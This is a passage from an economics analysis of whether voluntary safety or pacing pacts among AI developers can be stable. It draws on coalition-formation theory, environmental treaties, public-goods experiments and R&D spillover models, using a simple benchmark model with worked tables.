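Ray suggests a more modest rule, which is to ask what the remaining players would want to do once one has left. In his cartel example, the two remaining firms would split up even if they had never threatened to. Suppose the three firms together earn 36, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the other two earn 8 each. But all three would earn 9 each if the pair split up, so it does. The leaver ends up with 9 instead of the 16 it hoped for, and would have done better to stay and earn 12.

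He contrasts this with a public good. Three players get 1 each by cooperating. If one leaves, the other two get 0.25 each if they keep cooperating and nothing if they split up, so they stay together, and the player who left gets 2. The gamma assumption therefore fits the cartel, and the delta assumption fits the public good.

The benchmark is only slightly closer to the public good. The three developers left behind prefer staying together to a complete break-up. But any one of them could follow the first leaver out without being worse off, and the first leaver would then get 5.5 and regret having left. Kóczy, in *Stationary consistent equilibrium coalition structures constitute the recursive core*, builds this kind of reasoning into the core by making the profit from leaving depend on the partition that the remaining players form. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*,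 likewise assume that every coalition rationally predicts how the whole society will divide.

A real developer could not make that prediction with certainty. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lets the leaver assign a probability to each possible grouping of the others. Gamma and delta are the two extreme cases, in which the leaver is certain that the others will break up (gamma) or stay together (delta).

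In the benchmark, let *p* be the probability that the other three stay together, and suppose that otherwise they all separate. A leaver expects 9.5·*p* + 3.5·(1 − *p*), which is more than 8 only if *p* is above 75%. For *n* developers, the threshold is

*p* = (*n* − 1) / (2·(*n* − 2))

| Number of developers | How sure a leaver must be that the others will stay together |
|---|---|
| 3 | Leaving never pays |
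| 4 | More than 75% |
| 5 | More than 67% |
| 10 | More than 56% |

The threshold falls towards 50% as the number of developers grows, so members of a larger pact need to be more doubtful about one another. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos think such doubt is reasonable, because larger groups of outsiders have more trouble coordinating. They prove that the core is not empty if a leaver's confidence in the others falls fast enough as players are added. The benchmark cannot meet their conditions, since even the most pessimistic developer expects to gain from extra developers' efforts, but the table shows the same tension.

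The historical evidence on how others react is thin. As support for the gamma assumption, Chander cites the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which cannot come into force until all the current and potential nuclear powers have joined. But that rule is part of the treaty's text, so it is evidence that states can write such a condition and little evidence of what they would do without one. Chander also wondered whether the other signatories would abandon the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to take part, but they did not. The protocol came into force in February 2005, the month after the date on his paper, and it also survived Canada's later withdrawal.

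For AI developers, the answer probably depends on the kind of pact. The remaining members of a research pact would have little reason to stop work that they find useful. Three of the companies sued in *Buist* have been working together on safety even though Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown. A developer that left a research pact could reasonably be more than 75% sure that the others would continue, so delta seems the better assumption for this kind of pact.

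A pacing agreement is more like the cartel. The developers still holding back would lose customers and staff to the one that left. If each of the remaining three lost more than 2 in the benchmark's units this way, they would do better to abandon the agreement together, and no threat would be needed. The developer quoted on Lawfare, which expects to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably do the same, has more or less said it would react this way.

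A developer thinking of leaving a pacing agreement therefore has less reason to expect a free ride, and gamma is the more plausible assumption. That should discourage deliberate exits, but it would also make the agreement fragile, because a mere suspicion that one developer had stopped complying could set all four racing again.

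## Why stable coalitions come out small

The best-known result about voluntary treaties is that only two or three countries will join one, however many could. This result depends on the delta assumption, which is that a country thinking of leaving expects the other members to stay together. It was derived using a method from a study of price cartels.

### From cartels to treaties

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked whether a cartel can hold together when the firms outside it do better than its members. In their model, some of the firms in an industry set the price that maximises their joint profit, and cut their own output to keep the price up. The other firms sell at the same price but produce as much as they like, so an outsider always earns more than a member. The economist George Stigler had already noticed the problem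 in mergers. He wrote that a merger's promoter could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

It seems to follow that every member will leave. But a member cannot simply swap its own profit for an outsider's. Once it leaves, the cartel is smaller and the price falls, so it has to compare what it earns now with what an outsider would earn at the lower price. d'Aspremont and colleagues turned this comparison into two conditions:

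- A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stay.
- A coalition is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining while the other outsiders stay out.

A coalition that meets both conditions is stable, and with a finite number of firms, at least one stable coalition always exists. One way to find it is to start with a single firm and let others join one at a time, as long as each gains by joining. The process ends when no other firm wants to join or every firm has joined. No member wants to leave at that point either, because the last firm to join gained by joining and all the members are alike.

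However, the process can end early. In one worked example, only a three-firm cartel is stable when the industry has four or more firms. If firms are so small that one leaving the cartel doesn't affect the price, no cartel is stable.

Hoel (1992), Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied the two conditions to environmental treaties. According to a review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), this work found that typically two or three countries join unless something else rewards them for joining. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* used two models, including one in which countries deal with each other repeatedly, and concluded from both that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

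### Working out the limit

The benchmark model gives the same answer in a few lines. If *m* of the *n* developers sign a pact, total effort is *m² + n − m* (an effort of *m* from each member and 1 from each outsider), and the payoffs are:

member: *m²/2 + n − m*

outsider: *m² + n − m − 1/2*

A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a pact of *m* − 1. It does at least as well by staying if

*m²/2 + n − m* ≥ (*m* − 1)² + *n* − (*m* − 1) − 1/2

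The number of developers, *n*, cancels out. What remains simplifies to

*m²* − 4*m* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0

This holds only if *m* is between 1 and 3, so no pact with more than three members is internally stable, regardless of the number of developers.

A developer that leaves a pact of *m* members reduces its own effort from *m* to 1. Each of the *m* − 1 remaining members also reduces its effort by 1, because the pact has one fewer member to benefit. Total effort therefore falls by 2(*m* − 1), and the leaver loses that much benefit but saves *m²/2* − 1/2 in costs.

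| Size of the pact | Benefit lost by leaving | Cost saved by leaving | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 | 31.5 |

As the pact grows, the lost benefit rises linearly, but the saving rises with the square of the pact's size and soon exceeds the loss.

A pact of three is only just stable, because its members are indifferent between staying and leaving. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, assume that an indifferent country joins, which makes three the only stable size. If membership carried even a small extra cost, such as lawyers' fees, the limit would be two. A fourth developer would lose 1.5 by joining, so it stays out.

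The next table shows what pacts of these sizes achieve in the benchmark. For a pact of three, the share of the possible gain is 12(*n* − 2) / (*n*(*n* − 1)²), a formula Karp and Simon also derive.

| Number of developers | Gain from full cooperation | Gain from a pact of three | Share achieved by three | Share achieved by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 28% |
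| 5 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 18% |
| 6 | 75 | 24 | 32% | 12% |
| 10 | 405 | 48 | 12% | 4% |

Stable pacts are limited to three members regardless of the number of developers. With four developers, a pact of three still achieves most of what is possible, but with ten it achieves about an eighth.

Most of that gain goes to developers that did not sign. Compared with no pact, each member of a pact of three gains 2 and each outsider gains 6. With ten developers, the seven outsiders receive 42 of the total gain of 48.

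Cheaper safety work would not increase membership. A lower *c* leads every developer to do more safety work and raises every payoff, but it raises the reward for leaving in the same proportion. The stable pact still has three members and achieves the same share of the possible gain, although that gain is larger.

### What the argument assumes

Like the rest of the benchmark, the limit of three assumes identical developers, a single decision by each, and no payments or penalties. It also depends on these premises:

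1. A unit of effort benefits every developer equally, whether it is in the pact or not, and the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first.
2. Each extra unit of a developer's effort costs more than the one before, and the increase is always the same.
3. There is only one pact.
4. Members make the effort that is jointly best for them, and keep that promise while they remain members.
5. A developer that leaves expects the others to stay together and make the effort that is best for their smaller group.

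The calculation is not in dispute, so anyone who expects a larger pact has to reject at least one premise. Chander and Tulkens reject the premise about how a member who leaves expects the others to respond. Other economists have changed the assumed benefits, costs or ambition of the treaty, with mixed results.

### Large coalitions that achieve little

In some versions of the model, many countries do join, but mostly in cases where the treaty makes little difference. Economists call this pattern the paradox of cooperation.

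Karp and Simon show how this can happen with an example from a 2003 book by Barrett. Each country either cuts its emissions by one unit, at a cost of *c*, or does nothing. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. Cutting is therefore worthwhile for a coalition only if it has at least *c* members.

Suppose there are ten countries and *c* is 1.5. Two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile. A third would leave, since the other two would keep cutting without it. Full cooperation would be worth 85 in total, but a pact of two is worth only 17.

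Now suppose *c* is 8.5. The coalition needs nine members, and it is stable with exactly nine, because if any of them left, the other eight would stop cutting. It achieves 13.5 of a possible 15, or 90%. Participation is also high, yet the world gains less than it did from the pact of two.

The nine-country pact holds together because every member is indispensable. One country's cut is justified only when the benefits to all nine are counted, so cutting is barely worthwhile and the pact is worth little.

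Models in which countries differ can produce a similar pattern. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage from pollution. These countries make the coalition larger but contribute little to its emissions cuts. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a pact is working. The same would be true of a safety pact that many developers could sign without changing their plans.

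### When the coalition moves first

In the benchmark, outsiders make an effort of 1 whatever the members do, so it makes no difference who chooses first. But if extra effort becomes less valuable as total effort rises, outsiders will do less when members do more. A coalition that can set its target first, and make outsiders adjust to it, then has an advantage. A member that leaves gives up its share of that advantage, so larger coalitions can be stable.

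Barrett's 1994 model of treaties gave the coalition this leadership. In his numerical examples, the stable coalition could be almost any size, including every country, but it was large only when full cooperation would have been little better than no cooperation.

Some of those examples required countries to have negative emissions. In 2006, Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis excluded such cases and showed that, with the quadratic benefits and costs usual in these models, a stable coalition has at most four members. The same year, Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph instead kept emissions from falling below zero and found that larger coalitions could be stable. The limit of four therefore depends partly on how the model treats countries whose emissions have reached zero.

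In *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza think the paradox disappears once a model separates two decisions, how much to emit and how much to spend on cleaning up. If cleaning up is cheap, outsiders react strongly to what the coalition does, so the coalition gains from moving first and can be large. But each country would then clean up almost as much on its own, so the coalition adds little. If cleaning up is expensive and the damage is severe, as they believe is true of climate change, a large stable coalition would require impossible negative emissions.

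Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, asks how coalition members could commit to moving first, and why they would have this advantage over outsiders when all countries are identical. AI developers could perhaps commit by publishing a common safety standard, but they could revise it after seeing how their rivals responded, so leadership is a weak reason to expect a large pact.

### The shape of the cost curve

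Karp and Simon make a more serious objection. They point out that the pessimistic result depends on a particular assumption about costs that economists had adopted mostly for convenience.

The decision to join can be divided into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its effort to the level of the existing members, which leaves it worse off. Then all the members, now including the newcomer, raise their effort again because the pact has grown, which benefits the newcomer. In the benchmark, the *m*-th member loses (*m* − 2)²/2 in the first step and gains 1/2 in the second. The third member's loss and gain are equal, while the fourth member loses 2 and gains 1/2.

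The second step is small because costs rise steadily, so members respond to each newcomer with only one more unit of effort each. What matters is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Karp and Simon find two quite different outcomes when it does not rise in a straight line:

- If marginal cost rises faster and faster, a stable coalition has at most two members.
- If marginal cost rises more slowly over some range of effort, a coalition of any size can be stable, and can achieve up to 100% of the possible gain.

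The second outcome requires a big change in costs. Suppose there are five benchmark developers, and a new method makes marginal cost rise only one-ninth as fast once a developer's effort passes 4. A pact of all five would then choose an effort of 13 each instead of 5, and each member would get 16.5. If one left, the other four would drop back to 4 each, and the leaver would also get 16.5. A member would gain nothing by leaving, so the pact would be stable, though again only barely.

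A change of technology can have the same effect. In another of their examples, countries generate electricity from coal and can switch to gas or solar. Suppose that switching to gas removes half a unit of emissions at a cost of 0.6, that switching to solar removes a whole unit at a cost of 2.95, and that each unit removed is worth 1 to every country. (These numbers satisfy their conditions but are not theirs.) A pact of five would choose solar, and each member would get 5 − 2.95 = 2.05. If one left, the remaining four would do better with gas and switch to it, and the leaver would get only 2, so all five stay. Without the gas option, the stable pact would have three members.

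The example is fragile, as Karp and Simon warn such cases can be. If solar cost 3.05 instead of 2.95, members of the pact of five would get 1.95 each, and any one of them would do better to leave. A pact of two that uses gas is stable at either price, just as a pact of three remains stable with the new method even though a pact of five is stable too. Countries that started with the small pact could stay there, because the next country to join would be worse off.

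Karp and Simon show that large coalitions are possible without punishment, but not that they are likely. Among AI developers, the size of a stable coalition probably depends on what members promise. Testing could become cheaper to extend once a developer has built the tools and trained the staff, which would favour a large research pact. Delay seems more likely to favour a small one. If each further month of delay loses a developer more customers than the last, by a growing margin, a pacing agreement might hold only two members.

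### Asking for less

All these calculations assume that members do what is jointly best for them, which makes a large pact very demanding. In the benchmark, each member of a five-member pact must make five times the effort it would make alone, at 25 times the cost. Members would have less reason to leave a pact that required less effort.

In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett considered a treaty that sets the best level of effort every country will accept. He found that countries will often do better with this "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one, though he had to weaken the usual assumption about rationality somewhat to get this result.

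Finus kept the ordinary tests of internal and external stability. In his model, members make only a fraction of the effort that would be jointly best for them, and the same fraction applies whatever the size of the coalition. Call the fraction *α*. In the benchmark, each member then makes an effort of *α·m*, and it has no reason to leave if

*α²m²* − 2*α*(2*m* − 1) + 1 ≤ 0

When *α* is 1, this is the same condition as before and the limit is three. As *α* falls, the limit rises. The table gives the highest whole percentage at which every developer stays, calculated from the benchmark. It also compares this modest pact among all developers with an ambitious pact among three.

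| Number of developers | Effort asked, as a percentage of the joint best | Share of the possible gain | Share with an ambitious pact of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 92% | 67% |
| 5 | 65% | 81% | 45% |
| 6 | 56% | 72% | 32% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 12% |

With five developers, for instance, each makes an effort of 3.25 and gets 10.97. If one left, the other four would each reduce their effort to 2.6, and the leaver would get 10.9. The modest pact achieves almost twice as much as the ambitious one because all five contribute and the burden of effort rises so steeply that five moderate efforts are less burdensome than three large ones with the same total.

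This qualification is probably the most useful, since negotiators control a pact's terms but not its members' costs. But it does not remove the free-rider problem. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) confirms that modest targets can raise both participation and success but cannot achieve everything that full cooperation could. The more developers there are, the more of the possible gain a pact must give up to keep them all in, and a pact that kept in all of ten developers would achieve less than half of it.

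The starting point also matters. If three of five developers already have an ambitious pact, the two outsiders get 10.5 each. A modest pact of all five would raise that to 10.97, and the other three would gain too. If three of four developers have an ambitious pact, the outsider gets 9.5. It would refuse a modest pact of all four, which would give it only 7.65, even though the other three would each gain 2.15. An ambitious agreement among the first few developers could therefore make a broader one harder to reach later.

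A modest pact is stable only if its terms also depend on its membership. Suppose a pact fixed each member's effort at some level *q* above 1 and kept it there whoever left. A member that left would lose *q* − 1 in benefit and save (*q²* − 1)/2 in cost. The saving is larger for any *q* above 1, so no such pact would be stable. Each member stays in the modest pact of five because the other four would do less if it left. A fixed minimum standard for safety tests would not create that incentive.

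The members also have to resist raising the agreed effort after they join. If all five moved to the jointly best effort and nobody left, each would get 12.5 instead of 10.97. But if one left, the remaining four would prefer to work at their own joint best, so a developer that expected this would leave to get 16.5. Although the pact aims to get more done, it has to commit its members to modest terms before they join and keep them to those terms afterwards.

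Finus thinks the theory fits what treaties require. The Helsinki Protocol on sulphur, for example, required the same 30% cut from every party, although some could have cut more cheaply than others. But countries could also have agreed to low targets because they would have met them anyway, so such targets are not strong evidence for his explanation.

A pact can also ask for less by covering fewer things. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* studies countries that meet repeatedly and choose how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. If a treaty covers both, very few countries join. If it covers only emissions, the coalition may be much larger. When a country stays out, the others expect it to return for the next round of talks, so they sign only a short agreement in the meantime. Short agreements discourage investment, since a country with more green technology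 will have to accept larger cuts in the next round. The lower investment also hurts the country that stayed out, so it has a reason to join.

The threat of a shorter agreement is more credible than a threat to break up the coalition, because the remaining members would choose a short agreement anyway. An equivalent pact among AI developers would limit the pace of development and let each company decide how much to spend on safety research. The comparison holds only if a company that invested more in safety would have to accept tighter limits at the next renewal, and if the others would agree to a shorter pact when one developer stayed out.

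## What laboratory experiments and treaty membership show

The limit of three members applies to players who care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested this limit on people in laboratories and compared it with treaties that have dozens of parties. In small groups, people often want a pact that includes everyone or no pact at all. In larger groups, pacts tend to stay small unless the members can set their own terms.

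### All or nothing

Most of the experiments use a public-goods game. Each player gets some money every round and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which pays every player the same return.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups of four form an organisation within a public goods game. Each player received 20 points a round and chose whether to join. Those willing to join then learned how many had agreed and voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous vote. If they went ahead, each member had to contribute all 20 points, and the members shared a running cost of 2 points. Everyone else could contribute as they liked.

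In one version, each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to every player. Two members would lose points by contributing everything, but three would each end up with 23.3 points instead of 20, so the theory predicts an organisation of three. The fourth player would contribute nothing and end up with 44. In the other version, the return was 0.65 and two members were enough. At each return, 11 groups played 20 rounds with the organisation, and other groups played the same games without it.

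The predicted organisations were rare. All four players were members in 79 of the 95 organisations that formed at the lower return, and in 90 of the 132 that formed at the higher return. When exactly three players were willing to join at the lower return, they went ahead only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four were willing. Most of those who volunteered expected everyone else to volunteer too, so this was not a failure to coordinate on a smaller group.

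Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by fairness, since some people will give up money to avoid earning less than a free rider. At the lower return, each of three members would gain 3.3 points but fall 20.7 points behind the outsider. Even a member who minded each point of that gap only as much as losing 0.16 points would be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing. Because one refusal was enough to stop the group, three members who each had a 39% chance of refusing would go ahead only 23% of the time.

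The players may also have been bargaining. When no organisation formed at the lower return, they still contributed an average of 4.2 points each, which left them with about 22.5 points. A member who refused an organisation of three therefore gave up less than a point, and the same four people would try again in the next round. Such bargaining would resemble Chander's argument that a partial coalition would dissolve to bring everyone back to negotiations. Of the organisations formed, 70% included all four players in the first five rounds and 86% did in the last five.

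However, holding out also meant that no organisation formed in 57% of rounds at the lower return and 40% at the higher. The payoffs imply that an organisation of three would have achieved about 71% of the possible gain at the lower return, but the groups averaged only 51% over the 20 rounds. At the higher return, the predicted organisation of two would have achieved 48%, and the groups averaged 70%. Refusing to be exploited therefore helped most at the higher return, where the predicted organisation would have achieved less of the possible gain. Without the option of an organisation, groups achieved 25% at the lower return and 62% at the higher, although the difference between 62% and 70% could be due to chance.

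A pact of three among the benchmark's five developers would pose the same dilemma. Each member would be 2 better off than without a pact, but 4 worse off than each outsider. If developers refused to join for that reason, the five would get either all of the possible gain or none of it, instead of 45%.

### Easier terms, and who sets them

Getting everyone to join is harder in a group of ten. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, used the benchmark's payoffs with *b* = 10 and *c* = 2. At the University of Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten under one of five rules, for ten rounds after two practice rounds. The table converts their contributions into benchmark units, in which a selfish player acting alone makes an effort of 1 and full cooperation requires 10 from each player.

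| Rule | Members predicted | Members observed | Effort per player predicted | Effort per player observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | None | None | 1 | 2.5 |
| Members make the effort that is jointly best for them | 3 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Members make half that effort | 6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Members set their own minimum | 3 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| All ten players must take part in setting a minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 |

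With the standard, demanding terms, the average pact was close to the predicted three members. These players had no veto, so anyone who joined had to make the required effort however few others joined, and players could protect themselves from exploitation only by staying out. The pacts added little at first, because players without a pact were already making 2.5 times the selfish effort. That generosity faded, and over the last five rounds the groups with pacts did better than those without.

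By Finus and Maus's reasoning, halving the required effort should have attracted six members. It attracted no more members than the demanding terms did, and average effort was lower than with no pact at all. Effort was low partly because the experiment's rules prevented members from doing more than the pact required. In a pact of three, the requirement was 1.5 each, well below what players gave voluntarily without a pact.

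Letting the members set the terms worked better. After seeing how many had joined, each member proposed a minimum effort, and the lowest proposal became binding on all. About five players joined on average, and effort was higher than without a pact, though the evidence for that difference is weak because there were only ten groups under each rule.

Larger coalitions chose less demanding minimums. These came surprisingly close to the highest level at which, in theory, a coalition of that size is stable. For five members, that level is 65% of the joint best. A larger pact can therefore form with modest terms, but it seems to matter that members choose the terms after seeing who else has joined. Few developers might join a safety pact that fixed low requirements in advance, though developers who had negotiated the same requirements together might accept them.

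The fifth rule produced the most effort, but still less than half of full cooperation, because one reluctant player could hold back the other nine. The published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), concluded that the pessimistic theory was broadly right, since voluntary coalitions face a trade-off between participation and commitment. Changing the voting rule does not seem to remove this trade-off. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity with qualified and simple majorities, and reports that the rule affected how many players joined and how much they did, but made no significant difference to overall welfare.

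The theory is worse at predicting the effect of a larger benefit. In the benchmark, raising *b* does not change the size of the stable pact. In games with a fixed contribution, like Barrett's ten-country example, a larger benefit should make the pact smaller. *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods* (Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay, 2025) reports that Burger and Kolstad (2009) tested such a game and got results that did not match this prediction.

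Ball and colleagues found in their experiment that more people joined when the benefit was larger, and that allowing coalitions raised contributions. They explain this by assuming that players differ in how much they care about whoever earns least. Those who care more join the coalition, see how many others have joined, and then decide by majority vote whether all of them will contribute, which protects them from contributing alone. If developers behaved the same way, stronger evidence of danger could bring more of them into a pact, an effect the benchmark rules out.

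### Members who join and then cheat

In the experiments by Kosfeld and by Dannenberg, the rules forced members to keep their promises. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) let members break their promises and made the coalition pay for an inspector who checked members at random and fined those who cheated.

In theory, the cost of inspections should make coalitions larger. Suppose a contribution is worth 1 to every player and costs the contributor 2.5. Three members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, and a fourth would rather free ride. If each member also has to pay 1 for inspections, contributing is worthwhile only with at least four members, so four should join and contribute.

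Players instead contributed less in total than they did when compliance was automatic and free. Coalitions that needed more members formed less often, and a significant number of members cheated even though the expected fine made compliance the better choice. When the rules required everyone to join before a coalition could form, coalitions formed more often and contributions rose significantly, but members cheated at about the same rate. McEvoy and colleagues concluded that coalitions need stricter enforcement than the theory suggests. In a safety pact, penalties set to make cheating barely unprofitable would therefore probably be too weak.

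Outsiders may help with enforcement. McEvoy (2012) let players pay to punish one another, and found that free-riding outsiders were as likely as members to punish a member who broke its commitment. Outsiders benefit from the members' effort, so they have a selfish reason to want the members to comply. A developer that refused to sign a safety pact might still be quick to expose a member that cheated.

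### Treaties with dozens of parties

The average international environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and over three-quarters have more than five, according to Harstad. He cites Kolstad and Toman, who called this the "Paradox of International Agreements" because in theory such treaties should either not exist or not work. So either the theory is wrong about participation, or most large treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway.

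*International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004) gives evidence that treaties with many members require little. At the time of writing, 186 countries belonged to the United Nations climate convention, which set no specific targets for cutting emissions. Only 38 had originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol. The convention on cross-border air pollution had 48 members, but only 22 countries belonged to its Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions.

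The few studies that estimated the effect of treaties also supported this reading. They found that countries acting in their own interest would have made about the same cuts as they made under the Helsinki Protocol, its successor the Oslo Protocol, the original Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol. Some members did not even keep to the terms they had accepted. Observers counted more than 300 breaches a year of the treaty on trade in endangered species.

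This evidence has weaknesses. Nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty, so each estimate depends on a model of the country's self-interest. Kyoto's targets applied to 2008–2012, so anyone studying the protocol before 2004 could only compare promises with forecasts.

Practically every country has now ratified all four amendments to the ozone treaty. Finus had earlier pointed out that each stricter amendment had fewer members than the one before: 153 for the amendment of 1990, 128 for 1992, 63 for 1997 and 11 for 1999. But countries had also had less time to ratify the later ones. Since the treaty phased out a whole class of industrial chemicals, it is hard to argue that it only required what its members would have done anyway.

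Even so, the ozone treaty does not refute the theory. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals appeared, and the treaty restricted trade with outsiders, so its members had other reasons to stay. The Paris Agreement, which Ball and colleagues cite as a large coalition, is even weaker evidence against the theory because each country chooses its own target.

The case against the theory therefore rests more on models with different assumptions than on any particular treaty. In Harstad's model, large coalitions last because treaties leave investment in technology unregulated. The experiments also suggest that people's refusal to be exploited can lead to larger pacts than self-interest would produce, but they are better evidence for groups of four than for groups of 190.

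Membership counts cannot settle the dispute, because economists can attribute low membership to free riding and high membership to modest terms. A treaty would be stronger evidence against their account if it had many members, placed heavy demands on them, and offered no separate reward for joining. None of these treaties clearly meets all three conditions.

### From students to company boards

Most of this evidence comes from people playing for small sums. The average player earned €23.90 in Kosfeld's experiment and €10.68 in Dannenberg's, plus €1 for turning up. It is unclear whether company directors would behave the same way when billions are at stake and they have to answer to investors.

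Experience may also matter. In *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023) compared people who fish for a living with students in a game about managing a shared resource. The fishers paid for monitoring, which reduced poaching, and members of their coalitions generally earned more. Students formed coalitions less often, kept them small, and rarely paid for monitoring even when it would have been profitable. If AI companies are more like the fishers, experiments on students understate what the companies could achieve. But fishers know their resource from long practice, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI slowdown.

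Developers may also get fewer chances to learn. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of experiments, lists a lack of opportunities to learn among the main barriers to cooperation, along with the cost of institutions and remaining incentives to free ride. Kosfeld's groups had 20 rounds to discover that they all did better together, while developers might make only one or two serious attempts at a pacing agreement.

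The experiments also leave out commercial rivalry. Players who contributed earned less than free riders but did not lose customers or staff to them, as a developer in a pacing agreement could. The developer's board could therefore have a financial reason to reject the partial pacts that players rejected as unfair.

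## Whether a safety pact helps or hurts those outside it

The limit of three members depends on outsiders getting the full benefit of whatever members do. That assumption is reasonable for clean air, but a safety pact could leave outsiders worse off, for instance if members kept their findings to themselves and sold safer products. A developer would then have less reason to stay out, and the members might have a reason not to let it in.

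### Cartels and customs unions

In *Stable coalition structures with externalities*, the economist Sang-Seung Yi (1997) sorted coalitions by whether their growth helps or hurts outsiders. Output cartels and coalitions that provide a public good help outsiders, and both tend to stay small.

Other coalitions harm outsiders as they grow. The members of a customs union abolish tariffs among themselves but keep a common tariff on everyone else, so an outsider's exporters lose business. These coalitions tend to become large because each new member makes staying outside worse.

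Currarini (2002), in *Stable Organizations with Externalities*, attributes the difference to what a member faces if it leaves and the others stay together. When spillovers are negative, the departing member cannot free-ride and has to compete against a united group without the advantages of membership.

Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, group eight economic models by whether a coalition helps outsiders (positive spillovers) or harms them (negative spillovers). A coalition of everyone is stable in both models with negative spillovers but in none of the six with positive spillovers, which include cartels. Joint research appears in both groups because it helps outsiders if they can easily imitate the results and harms them if they cannot.

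The benchmark can show how much of the benefit has to reach outsiders before free riding becomes a problem. Suppose a unit of members' effort is still worth 1 to each member, but only *s* to an outsider. In a pact of all *n* developers, each gets *n²/2*. A developer that left would get *s*·(*n* − 1)² from the others' effort and 0.5 from its own, so it stays if

*s* ≤ (*n* + 1) / (2·(*n* − 1))

| Number of developers | Largest share of the benefit that can reach outsiders if everyone is to stay |
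|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 10 | 61% |

A pact among all developers is therefore stable, however many there are, if outsiders get half the benefit or less. The small-coalition result applies to benefits that members can't or won't keep to themselves.

### How a rival's research can help or hurt

Economists have analyzed joint research in most detail for firms that do research to cut production costs. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied two firms that cooperate in research while competing for customers.

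Suppose one firm's research cuts its own unit cost by 1, and leaked findings cut its rival's by *β*. The rival gains from its lower costs but loses from facing a competitor whose costs have also fallen. In the standard model, where demand is linear and firms choose how much to produce, the effect on the rival's sales is proportional to 2*β* − 1. The research therefore helps the rival if more than half of the cost reduction leaks, and hurts it if less than half does.

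Two firms that set their research budgets jointly will spend more than they did as rivals only if enough of each firm's research leaks to the other. When little leaks, each firm does research partly to take sales from the other, so they will spend less if they set their budgets jointly. A reversed inequality and some typos obscured this result in the original article, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin published a correction in 1990. If developers now do safety work mainly to win customers from one another, as Zuckerberg's argument about customers suggests, a pact that set their safety budgets jointly could reduce their spending on safety.

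In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang distinguished two things a research pact might do: share findings and set budgets jointly. An example with three identical firms shows how much the difference matters. Before any research, the most any customer would pay is 100 above the cost of production, and a firm must spend 4*z²* to cut that cost by *z*. Firms in a pact share all their findings and set their budgets to maximise their joint profit, but they still compete for customers. Between firms that are not in a pact together, a fraction of findings leaks.

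| Share of findings that leaks | Profit with no pact | Each member of a pact of two | The outsider | Each member of a pact of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 591 | 773 | 335 | 727 |
| 50% | 667 | 727 | 596 | 727 |
| 80% | 681 | 706 | 689 | 727 |
| 100% | 677 | 689 | 724 | 727 |

(These profits are in different units from the benchmark's payoffs.)

A two-member pact cuts the outsider's profit by more than two-fifths if nothing leaks. If everything leaks, the outsider gains 47 and each member only 12, so the free-rider problem returns. The outsider breaks even when about 77% leaks.

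So a research pact helps its members' competitors only if much of its research leaks. According to *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008), a review of this literature, further research by a pact of *k* members encourages outsiders to do more research only if the share that leaks is above *k*/(*k* + 1). In this model, the same threshold determines whether the members' extra research raises outsiders' profits. The threshold is 67% for a pact of two and 80% for a pact of four, since an outsider to a larger pact has more rivals whose costs have fallen. The outsider in the example needs 77% leakage to benefit, because the members also gain by pooling what they would have discovered anyway.

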